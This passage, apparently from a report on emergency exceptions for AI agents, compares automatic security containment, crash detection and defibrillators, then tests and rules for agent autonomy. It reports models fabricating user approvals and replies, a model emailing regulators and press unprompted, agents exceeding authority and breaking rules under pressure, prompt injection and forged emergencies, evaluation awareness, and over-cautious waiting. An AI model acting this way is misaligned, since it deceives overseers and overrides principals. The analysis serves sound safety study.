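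A hospital can reduce this danger by keeping a separate read-only copy of essential records and practising with it. The agent can help by blocking only the connections the attack is using. Microsoft's security software includes a narrower form of containment for critical systems, which lets those systems keep running during an attack.

### Security software that acts by itself

That software, called Defender, already takes holding actions without asking anyone. Microsoft tells customers to leave this automatic containment on, but recommends review mode for security alerts when they use its cloud-repair agent. The two recommendations are compatible because containment is limited to a few kinds of action. Microsoft lists blocking a suspicious device's communications, suspending a compromised account, and restricting what an account can do on protected machines.

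Microsoft is also previewing a stronger action that cuts a computer off from almost everything except security services. According to trackr.live's blog post *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, which cites Microsoft's documentation, this applies only to employees' workstations. Defender could therefore contain the server at 03:00 but not automatically isolate it in full.

Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after first detecting malicious activity. Correlating alerts and choosing an action took 102 of those seconds, and carrying it out took 26. An employee had opened the malicious file earlier, possibly by as much as 53 minutes, so the 128 seconds don't cover the whole attack. Microsoft also chose to publicise this case, which was a success.

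According to Microsoft, Defender takes containment actions only on alerts that prove right at least 99% of the time. That is far above the 14% threshold for disconnecting the server. The extra caution is reasonable for software that many companies use, because the software has no information about how much an interruption would harm each of them. But the 99% figure comes from Microsoft's own data and doesn't show how many attacks Defender fails to contain because the evidence is too weak. Even with at least 99% accuracy, up to 100 of every 10,000 containments would be mistakes.

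Staff need a quick way to undo automatic containment actions. They can release a device or restore an account from the incident page, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that full isolation ends by itself after a set period. This limits the harm from a false alarm when nobody is available to correct it, but it could reconnect an infected machine while everyone is asleep. A company should choose a short period for a machine that people need urgently and a longer one for an archive that can stay offline until morning.

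Containment can also prevent people from undoing it. Marcio Enriquez, a student at the security training organisation SANS Institute, simulated an attack on a test network with 18 user accounts. Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's central login system. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) argues for safeguards that consider each account's privileges. An agent should therefore never disable the last account that could reverse its action.

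In spring 2025, Enriquez saw Defender respond to a stolen password by suspending the account and restricting logins on several devices. The company's analysts mistook the effects for an attacker spreading through the network and began an emergency response, according to CSO Online. Defender marks its actions on the incident page, but an agent should also tell the people who will notice the effects, and make clear that it caused them.

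A single fault can trigger the same mistake in many places at once. In April 2025, a Microsoft service for detecting stolen passwords locked people out of their accounts at numerous organisations. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that some of the accounts had passwords their owners used nowhere else. Microsoft blamed an internal logging error, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. Each lockout was reversible, but thousands of them can overwhelm the staff who have to reverse them. Limiting how many machines or accounts an agent may contain before a person reviews its actions would reduce the damage, though a fast attack might reach that limit too.

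### How quickly attackers move

The case for automatic containment depends on whether people have time to respond. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access to a network and their first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. ReliaQuest's fastest case of data theft took six minutes.

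ReliaQuest says defenders using AI agents contain an attack in four minutes on average, while those responding manually take 16 hours. ReliaQuest sells the automation, and companies that buy it may be better prepared in other ways. But even if manual response really took one hour instead of 16, it would be too slow for the average attack.

Another widely quoted figure, 22 seconds, is easy to misread. It comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It is the median time in 2025 between one criminal group breaking in and passing its access to another, down from more than eight hours in 2022. These hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the second group still has work to do afterwards. Across all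 the investigations, attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them.

These numbers don't justify acting instantly in every case. An average of about half an hour leaves time to spend ten minutes trying to phone a manager, but not to wait until morning. The fastest attackers, though, would have finished their first move well within Defender's 128 seconds. The averages are measured from when an attacker gets in, so the agent at 03:00, which is already seeing files disappear, probably has less time than they suggest.

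### Phones that call for help unless someone cancels

The existing system most similar to the household agent is Apple's Crash Detection, which makes an iPhone or Apple Watch call the emergency services after a severe car crash. Apple says the device first sounds an alarm and displays an alert for ten seconds. If the owner neither calls for help nor dismisses the alert, the device starts a 30-second countdown with louder sounds and strong vibration. When the countdown ends, it calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message with the location, and texts the owner's emergency contacts.

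The countdown gives a conscious person an easy way to refuse, and it delays help only briefly for someone who is badly hurt. The device treats silence as a sign that the owner may be unable to answer, which is a much more reliable inference in a wrecked car than on a ski slope.

After the iPhone 14 came out in 2022, emergency centres in Colorado's ski areas began receiving calls about crashes that had not happened. The Colorado Sun reported that Summit County received 71 automated crash notifications in one December weekend, none of them for an emergency. From 13 to 22 January, the county received another 185 false alerts, according to Advisory Board (2023). The devices registered hard falls and sudden stops as car crashes, and skiers with phones deep in their pockets often missed both the countdown and the dispatcher's return call.

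A false call barely affects the phone's owner, but it can keep another caller waiting. In Summit County, if a skier didn't answer, a deputy had to ask ski patrollers to check the location. Cook County in Minnesota usually has one dispatcher on duty, and an official there estimated that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. A designer who considers only the harm to the owner will set the threshold for calling too low.

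Vail's dispatchers were receiving about 20 of these calls a day, but two phones did report the same real car crash. Dispatchers very rarely had the problem of false alarms with Android phones, according to Android Authority (2023), so this many were avoidable.

The original design allowed 20 seconds to cancel, half the present total. A longer wait helps a skier who notices the phone after half a minute, but not one who can't feel it at all. Checking whether the person is still moving would help both, since someone skiing down the mountain is unlikely to be unconscious. Apple's separate fall detection already uses this kind of evidence, calling automatically if the wearer can't move after a hard fall.

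The household agent could tell the man with chest pain aloud that it will call an ambulance in 30 seconds unless he tells it not to. It should speak in the room where he is and check that the speaker works, because he cannot refuse if he doesn't hear it. It should also tell the dispatcher what it knows rather than what it infers. In 2022, Apple's recording stated that the owner "was in a severe car crash", which was false for all 71 of those skiers. The agent could instead say, "He said his chest hurt and has not answered for 30 seconds", which would let the dispatcher judge how urgent the call is.

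### Defibrillators that wait before acting

An implantable defibrillator sits in a patient's chest and monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms. It can treat them with a shock or with pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses meant to restore a normal rhythm. It has to act without approval because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. But it can also misclassify a harmless fast heartbeat as dangerous, and a needless shock is painful and can itself disturb the heart.

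MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial of 1,500 patients, tested whether implanted defibrillators should be slower to act. The patients had weak hearts but no history of the dangerous rhythms. One group's devices had conventional settings, another's treated only faster heart rates, and the third's waited longer before treating. The results below, from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), show the share of patients affected.

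| | Conventional | Faster rate required | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Monitor only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| Response at 200–249 beats a minute | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| Response at 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| First needless treatment of any kind | 20% | 4% | 5% |
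| Needless shocks | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| First treatment of a genuinely dangerous type of rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Deaths | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new settings cut needless treatment by at least three quarters, but nearly all of the reduction was in pacing, and the differences in needless shocks were small enough to be due to chance. Deaths fell by about half among patients whose devices required a faster rate. They also fell with the longer wait, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. There were few deaths (roughly 34 with conventional settings and 16 with the higher rate), and the American College of Cardiology calls the results "hypothesis generating".

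The devices with new settings also gave less treatment for rhythms of the dangerous type, yet patients didn't faint more often. Many of those rhythms apparently stopped by themselves. So a device with conventional settings could identify a rhythm correctly and still treat a patient who didn't need it. An agent can make the same mistake with a server that is short of memory. The shortage may be real, but if a large job is about to finish and free the memory, restarting the server interrupts customers unnecessarily.

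A later trial, ADVANCE III, compared devices that needed 18 fast intervals out of 24 before acting with devices that needed 30 out of 40. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer test led to fewer needless shocks without more fainting. Waiting helps here, even with no one to consult, because the device keeps measuring whether the rhythm continues or stops. An agent waiting for its manager should likewise keep checking whether the danger continues.

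The device waited 60 seconds in the slowest of the three bands, at 170 beats a minute, but only 2.5 seconds at 250. A company could set its server's waits the same way, allowing ten minutes if a few files are changing and a few seconds if thousands are. It would have to test those numbers itself, because ransomware is much less likely than a fast heartbeat to stop on its own.

Another proposal, in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, is to ask patients through a phone app to confirm treatment before the defibrillator delivers it. A patient who feels well could hold off a shock. But if the device waited too long, a patient could faint and be injured, so it would need a time limit, after which it delivers the shock without an answer.

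### Why a narrow device is easier to trust

All of these machines act on authority given in advance. A doctor programs the defibrillator, a company switches on Defender's containment, and a phone's owner can turn off Crash Detection, though Apple turns it on by default. None of them decides for itself which rules to suspend in an emergency.

Emergency devices that can take only a few fixed actions are testable. A defibrillator monitors heart rhythms and has two basic treatments, so researchers can compare its settings in a trial and see whether patients live longer. An agent with access to all of a company's systems could combine thousands of actions in ways that nobody has tried. The success of devices with a few fixed actions is good evidence for giving such an agent a tested set of holding actions, but little evidence that the agent can safely invent one.

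A general agent can look beyond a single sensor and check whether a phone is on a ski slope, or whether the company scheduled a backup for 03:00. A company can benefit from this without giving the agent more power by letting it use such information to hold back, but not to go beyond its approved actions. If the agent finds the backup in the schedule, it can leave the server connected and keep ringing the manager. It still has to ask for approval to wipe the server, even if it finds a reason to think that nothing else will work.

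## Checking for false, forged and self-made emergencies

Even a well-chosen holding action does needless harm if there is no emergency. Somebody may have faked the emergency, or the agent may have caused it or misread an ordinary situation.

### Why criminals like emergency exceptions

An approval rule protects a company even when its agent is gullible, because an attacker who fools the agent still has to fool the approver. Under an emergency exception, the attacker only has to persuade the agent that disaster is close and that nobody can answer in time. Both claims also discourage the agent from checking whether they are true.

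Criminals have exploited a similar exception operated by people. American police can ask a technology company for a customer's data without a warrant if someone is in imminent danger. Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake Emergency Data Requests used to acquire PII* explains that these emergency data requests rely on implied trust that only authorised staff can send them. PYMNTS's *FBI Alerts Companies About Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* notes that hackers were already abusing police email accounts in 2022. By late 2024, criminals were offering this as a service, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

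The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) gives examples from criminal forums. In August 2023, someone was charging $100 to teach people how to make fake requests. In March 2024, a seller claimed to have government email accounts from more than 25 countries, and in August 2024 a seller also offered genuine stolen subpoenas. In December 2023, criminals were telling companies that someone would suffer greatly or die unless they handed over the data immediately. PayPal received a fake request about a child-trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code, but refused it.

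Checking the sender's address can't expose a request from a hacked police account, because the address is real. The FBI suggests looking for doctored signatures and for legal codes from the wrong country. If doubts remain, it recommends contacting both the sender and the authority the request supposedly came from. Contacting the authority is more important, because a reply to a hacked account goes to the criminal. The company should call the police force on a number it didn't get from the request.

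The FBI doesn't say how many fake requests succeeded, or how often companies delayed genuine ones while checking them. A company would need both figures to know whether its own checks were too weak or too strict.

### False urgency in what agents read

An AI agent can meet the same trick in more places, because it reads emails, web pages, support tickets and log files, and strangers can write in many of them. For example, the household agent might get an email, apparently from the man's daughter, saying that he has collapsed and asking for the code to his front door. Or a criminal who wants to stop the company's orders might write fake ransomware alerts into a log. If the agent then disconnects the server, it stops the orders for the criminal.

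Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. Developers test their models' resistance to it and publish the results in system cards, which report the tests done on a new model. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports that the model was less resistant than its predecessor in some settings, although the company's other safeguards closed the gap in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls that model the company's most resistant so far on an outside benchmark.

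But a forged emergency doesn't have to contain any instructions. False facts are enough if they would justify something the agent already has permission to do, so a model could do well on these tests and still believe the fake alerts. The Mythos 5.1 card also includes a measure closer to this problem, which is how readily the model treats a claim of permission it can't verify as genuine. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Claude Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5.

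The agent should confirm an emergency with a source that the sender doesn't control. For the server, that could be the disk's activity records or a monitoring system on another machine. For the email, the agent can speak to the man, or ring his daughter on a number he saved months ago.

Attackers can fake an emergency, but they can also make a real one look routine. If they have administrator access to the server, they may be able to add their own program to its backup schedule, and an agent that finds it there will leave it running. So the agent should check a copy of the schedule stored elsewhere.

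If the agent can't confirm the claim in time, it can still choose a response that would be useless to a forger. Suppose the man doesn't answer and his daughter's phone is off. The agent can call an ambulance and tell the dispatcher that the report came by email. This gets the man help if the email is genuine, without giving a burglar the door code if it is forged.

### When the agent's own records are wrong

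An agent can also produce false evidence itself. Anthropic found examples when it monitored its staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards). In one case, the system required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. In another, a user had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a person with a made-up name had congratulated it, and it reset the count.

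Anthropic found workarounds like the invented approval in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and erratic behaviour like the invented reply in fewer than 0.001%. Even rare fabrications matter here, because an emergency exception depends on knowing whether somebody approved and whether anybody answered. This is another reason to take those records from the approval and paging systems rather than from the agent.

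Agents that work for weeks also rely on their own notes, which can become wrong without anyone tampering with them. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had seven models keep notes on who could approve what as the rules changed. Two other models then acted on the notes. In the worst results, the notes wrongly showed permission for 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and when they did, the acting models went ahead 99.0% of the time.

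Cerruti and colleagues also mention an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when its software condensed a long history, and it deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review. Before an agent uses an emergency exception, it should reread the original rule and any refusals rather than rely on its summary of them.

### Emergencies the agent caused

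Sometimes the danger is real, but the agent brought it about. The law is usually unsympathetic to people in this position. In *State v. Warshow* (1979), a case about protesters at a nuclear power plant, the Vermont Supreme Court set out four conditions for pleading necessity as a defence to a crime:

1. The emergency arose through no fault of the person who acted.
2. It was imminent and serious enough that the person could reasonably expect harm.
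3. There was no reasonable way to avoid the harm without committing the crime.
4. The harm was serious enough to outweigh the crime.

An AI agent's exception already needs something like the last three conditions. The first adds a question about the past.

Public procurement has a similar rule. European Union law normally makes public bodies advertise large contracts so that suppliers can compete. Directive 2014/24/EU lets them skip this in cases of extreme urgency, but only if they are not responsible for the urgency and could not have foreseen the events that caused it. Without these conditions, an official who wanted to favour one company could let the old contract run out and then say there was no time for a competition.

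An agent could do the same, even without meaning to. Suppose it drafted the woman's benefits appeal three weeks ago but doesn't ask for her consent until 23:50 on the last day. She can't answer in time, so the agent seems to have an emergency. If a company excuses this, an agent trained to finish its tasks may learn to ask late so that it can act without approval.

But if a rule bars the agent from acting because the delay was its own fault, the woman loses her appeal. A criminal court decides after the emergency, so it can refuse a defence without making the emergency worse. A rule that stops an agent during an emergency may harm the people the agent was supposed to help.

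*The Law of Stop* (2026) has an even clearer example, in which an agent that controls an oven lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account and no idea how the system works. The agent is at fault, but it is also the only one there that can turn the oven off, so it would be absurd to forbid it from doing so.

The company should therefore judge whether an agent may act separately from whether it is to blame for the emergency. An agent that caused the danger may still take a holding action, because permission depends on what will happen next. A successful rescue doesn't remove the agent's blame for what it did earlier. For example, if the agent's own faulty program destroys $50,000 of files before the agent stops it, the company should record a loss of $50,000, not a saving of the $250,000 that the program might have gone on to destroy.

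The Model Penal Code, a draft that has influenced many American states, makes a similar distinction. People who carelessly create an emergency can still plead necessity, unless carelessness is enough to convict them of the offense charged.

An agent that caused the problem should have less freedom to repair it, though, because whatever led to the first mistake may also spoil the repair. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found many file searches stuck on its machine and its commands hanging. It then tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the incident as minor, but an agent doing this on a busy server could cause a second emergency.

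An agent may also cause an emergency through something worse than carelessness. *The Law of Stop* describes another scenario, in which an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't immediately restore the water supply, because the plants need days to recover. The agent may know the power network better than anyone, but the operators have no reason to trust it with the recovery. They should let it release the electricity, then use people or a separate system for the rest of the work.

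Before acting, the agent can check a log of its own actions to see whether it caused the emergency. If its own account started the encryption program, the cause is probably a mistake rather than ransomware, and the agent should pause the program instead of cutting off the server. It should also admit this in its first message to the manager. The agent must not be able to edit the log, since an agent that caused the damage has the most to gain from a different explanation.

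### Models that find wrongdoing and act on it

An agent can also misjudge a situation that nobody forged and that it did not cause. The best-known experiments are about wrongdoing. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious misconduct by its users. When it had command-line access and instructions such as "act boldly", it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police.

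In the published example, the model was an assistant at a simulated drug company, with instructions to follow its conscience even when this conflicted with routine procedures. While answering a loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects, misreport three deaths and destroy the original data on a fixed date. It emailed regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could step in.

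An emergency exception is for principals who can't answer. It doesn't cover this case, though it looks like an emergency with lives at risk and a deadline, because these principals would have refused. The most urgent risk was losing the data, as the model wrote in its email. Saving a copy inside the company would have prevented that loss and left time to find someone uninvolved, such as a compliance officer. Nobody could recall the email if the documents turned out to be a draft or a misunderstanding. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire when the model has incomplete or misleading information.

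Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases (about 14%) for Opus 4, 45 (11%) for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 (10%) for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 (9%) for Sonnet 4. The testers wrote many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. On its website, Anthropic says the overly bold actions have appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually broad access to tools and instructions that stressed initiative.

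Later tests suggest that models respond partly to narrative cues. In October 2025, Anthropic released an auditing tool and used it to place models in fictional organisations with apparent misconduct. The Decoder reports that whether the models told outsiders depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and whether the organisation's leaders were complicit. Some tried to report "misconduct" that the scenario described as harmless. This is a serious problem for an emergency exception, because a model can recognise the signs of an emergency without checking that anyone would be hurt.

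The evidence from 2026 is mixed. For the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model and had another model score the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a required human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5. It ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is too eager to finish its tasks, not that it seeks more control. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often these behaviours would occur at a real company.

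### Models under time pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built *PropensityBench* to test whether pressure makes models break rules. They gave each model a task and two tools that could finish it, one safe and one harmful. They warned the model not to use the harmful tool, but made the safe one return errors. Then they added one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Applying each kind of pressure to 979 scenarios produced 5,874 tasks.

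All six kinds of pressure, including time pressure, made harmful choices more common. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% on the study's measure of harmful choices under pressure, the highest of the models the study highlights, while OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, although the warnings were the same. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the exact figures are out of date. The study has no tasks in which breaking the rule would have been right, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell a real emergency from a false one.

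A deadline stated in the instructions also differs from one the agent encounters while working. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes urgent wording from pressure that builds as the permitted actions become slower, more expensive or impossible. The agent at 03:00 faces both, since the alert is alarming and the approval isn't coming. A company that tests its agent only by adding "URGENT" to the request will miss the second kind of pressure.

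Cerruti and colleagues also added messages that combined urgency, high stakes and arguments for a different action, without changing the agent's permissions. In their finance tasks, unauthorised actions rose from 18.0% to 23.9%, though the experiment can't show how much of that increase came from urgency alone.

Urgent wording may also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models gave shorter answers to science and maths questions when the prompt sounded urgent. Shorter answers may be sensible for a quiz, but an agent that reasons less in an emergency may skip the check that would have revealed a false alarm.

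### Tests of needless waiting

Most of the tests above check whether agents act too soon, and tests for waiting too long are harder to find. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) includes scenarios very close to the server case, in which an agent needs approval for a major decision and a simulated attacker urges it to treat silence as consent. An agent passes if it keeps observing, recommending, alerting, asking or refusing until a person decides, so an agent that watched the program encrypt every file would pass.

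*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses cases in which the agent should hold back, for example because the request is ambiguous or because it should flag a risk and ask for confirmation. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested instructions telling agents when to quit a task. Safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The study concludes that agents have a strong "compulsion to act", and that these instructions are an easy way to reduce it. But quitting during an emergency can lead to serious harm, so a company that adds such an instruction should also test it on emergencies.

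*SteerBench-Work* (2026) instructed agents in all 15,900 trials not to consult a person merely because they were about to commit to an action. It told them to continue if the action was internal, reversible, free, well supported by current evidence and within their normal permissions. Emergencies are harder because the agent has to decide about actions that fail at least one of these conditions.

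*DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios about when an agent should act and when it should ask, found two problems that affect any such test. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task than when only judging what an agent should do, so a questionnaire makes agents look more careful than they are. A model could also get a high score with a policy that ignored what had changed between scenarios. For instance, an agent that always waits will do well if most of the test cases call for waiting.

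System cards count refusals of harmless requests, which are a related mistake. Opus 4.8 had substantially fewer of these than Opus 4.7 and also took fewer reckless actions, which is encouraging because it shows that a developer can reduce both kinds of error at once. But refusing a harmless request is different from waiting for approval while harm occurs.

### Models that suspect a test

Staged emergencies often look staged, and recent models notice this. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audit, they found signs in 43% of the conversations that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, and complains that Anthropic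 barely estimates how much the suspicion changed behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that suspects a test may wait because it expects the testers to reward caution, and then act rashly when it believes an emergency is real. It might also fail to act in a real emergency because it thinks it is being tested. For example, a ransomware attack at 03:00 with the manager out of reach is the kind of scenario a tester would invent, so a model might treat a real attack as an exercise.

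Ordinary use also reveals things that tests miss. OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model mentioned above after it did things that pre-deployment tests had not caught. A company should therefore give an agent very limited emergency powers at first, however well it has done in testing.

### A test that pairs real and false emergencies

A company should test whether an agent can use an emergency exception by giving it pairs of cases. Each pair contains a real emergency and a false one that differ only in one fact the agent can check. An agent that responds only to alarming words will treat both the same way.

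| Real emergency | False emergency | Where the agent can find the difference |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown program is encrypting the server's files | The company's new backup program is encrypting them | The backup schedule on another machine |
| The woman's right to appeal lapses tonight | An email wrongly says that it does | The tribunal's original letter |
| The man with chest pain has stopped answering | The speaker is broken, so he never heard the question | The speaker's status and the motion sensor |
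| Police ask a phone company's agent to locate a kidnapped child | A criminal sends the same request from a hacked police account | The police force's published phone number |

Cerruti and colleagues built their benchmark in a similar way. Each authorised request has a twin that differs in one detail and is not authorised, and they count both the legitimate actions an agent fails to take and the unauthorised ones it takes. When they told the note-keeping models to record only permissions from an authorised approver, unauthorised actions fell from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance but rose from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where legitimate actions also fell from 88.4% to 78.7%. A company that tested the instruction only on finance tasks would have missed the worse results in cybersecurity.

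The agent should get credit for a pair only if it handles both cases correctly. An agent that always acts or always waits gets half the individual cases right but none of the pairs. One that chooses at random between acting and waiting would get only a quarter of the pairs right.

The agent should have working tools and a running clock, because models are less careful when they act than when they answer questions. The company should run each pair with both calm and urgent wording, and the agent should act the same way in both versions. The company should also run each pair with approvers who reply quickly, slowly or not at all. To make the test less obvious, it can place the cases in the middle of long, ordinary jobs. Some pairs should involve a problem the agent caused, and some should involve a principal who has already refused.

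The company then has to weight the two errors, because half the test cases are real emergencies but very few alarms in practice are. Suppose an agent acts in 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. At the 2% rate calculated earlier, perhaps 20 of 1,000 real-world alarms are attacks. The agent would stop 19 of them and act on 49 false alarms. The table uses the earlier figures for the server, in which an unanswered attack costs $300,000 on average, and assumes that acting prevents the whole loss.

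| Total loss over 1,000 alarms | Disconnect the server | Wipe the server |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait for approval | $6 million | $6 million |
| Let this agent decide | $2.75 million | $98.3 million |
| Always act | $49 million | $1.96 billion |

The same agent with the same test results is good enough to disconnect servers but not to wipe them. If it still stopped 95% of attacks, letting it wipe servers would be better than always waiting only if it acted on fewer than about 0.3% of false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the company would have to test the agent on more than 1,000 different false emergencies without it making a mistake. For disconnection, where the limit is about 12%, around 25 would be enough.

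## Writing the rule: no exception, listed actions or a general standard

A company has to decide in advance what its agent may do without approval if an attack comes at 03:00. It can allow no exception, so that the agent always waits for approval. It can list the emergencies it foresees and the steps the agent may take in each. Or it can let the agent do whatever is reasonably necessary in an emergency. Lawyers call a precise instruction, such as a speed limit, a rule, and a general one, such as "drive carefully", a standard.

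### No exception

The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires the model and the user to agree on a scope before a complex task. The scope covers the goals the model may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and the points at which it must stop and ask. The model must stay within that scope until the original user or developer approves a change, and "no exceptions apply", even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest.

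OpenAI suggested recording each scope with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, restrictions on the tools and any other details. In its example of a business trip to London, the model may book flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and local transport, spend up to $4,000, and take up to 24 hours. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope.

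The timer stops a forgotten agent from working indefinitely, but it can also run out during an emergency. If the server agent's scope ends at 03:05, the agent must stop five minutes after the alarm. OpenAI's guidance on side effects reduces this danger a little. Under it, the model should make backups, try a dry run, and record how to reverse what it has done before taking an irreversible step, in case a crash or a stop order interrupts it. The model should also prefer steps it can reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse.

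The best argument for allowing no exception is that nobody can talk the agent into one by faking an emergency. OpenAI told its models not to reinterpret higher-ranking rules even if a lower-ranking message warns that "1000s of people will die". A company can also check compliance by comparing the agent's log with what the agent was authorized to do. Agents already exceed their authority too often. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents doing so in 19.2% of test runs.

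If the rule allows no exception, the agent waits even when waiting is plainly wrong. Neely (2026), in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*, accepts that a hard stop at the wrong moment is a failure, but sees this as a reason to plan the recovery rather than remove the limit. That is persuasive for work that can restart in the morning, but no recovery plan can bring back files that had no backup, or the woman's right to appeal after midnight. Allowing no exception makes most sense for a company with staff on duty all night, or for actions like wiping a server, where a mistake does far more harm than a delay.

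OpenAI's rule also leaves room for emergencies, because a scope can cover them in advance. For example, the record could authorise the agent to disconnect a server after ten minutes without a reply. The rule only stops the agent from granting itself an exception during an emergency.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The changes that bear on emergencies are more cautious than this apparent move towards a general standard.

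Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the order of priority among instructions had not fundamentally changed. Mowshowitz also quotes an instruction that the model not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Dworkin made much the same point about hypothetical consent.

Users can now explicitly override the guidance on side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec, which used to be a rule that no user could override. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), reports that some side effects now need explicit and specific permission, including large burdens on the user that the request doesn't naturally imply and harm to other people beyond what social norms accept. An instruction such as "Disconnect server 4 if nobody answers within ten minutes" is probably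 specific enough to cover taking a company's order system offline, but "Use your judgement in an emergency" may not be.

A new top-level rule also requires the model to obey authorised people who order it to pause or stop, because its judgement can be wrong even when its confidence is high. So a manager who wakes up halfway through an emergency can still halt the agent.

The sentence "No exceptions apply" is good evidence of OpenAI's position in October 2025, but OpenAI may have deleted it since, so a company should check the current text before relying on it. The comparison by 日本時事新聞 doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't mention the sentence and starts from the August 2026 edition, so it would not show an earlier deletion.

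### Listed actions

A list of approved actions is advance authorisation in its most useful form. It names the trigger, the steps the agent may take, the most it may spend and the date on which its authority ends. The woman with the benefits appeal could have agreed to something like this before she went into hospital:

| Part of the authorisation | What she agrees to |
|---|---|
| Trigger | She has not answered by 22:00 on the last day for appealing |
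| Permitted steps | Ring the ward, then send a short notice of appeal that says she has not confirmed it |
| Spending limit | $50, for a filing fee |
| Forbidden steps | Sending the full arguments, signing for her, or accepting a settlement |
| Expiry | Midnight that day, or as soon as she answers |

The agent only has to check the time and whether she has answered, and a developer can test every line of the table before anyone relies on it.

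A good list also includes warning signs that require the agent to ask the principal before acting. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's revision, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The payment system should also enforce the spending limit by refusing anything over $50, whatever the agent believes about the emergency. Neely points out that a budget alert is not a limit, because it only works if someone reads it.

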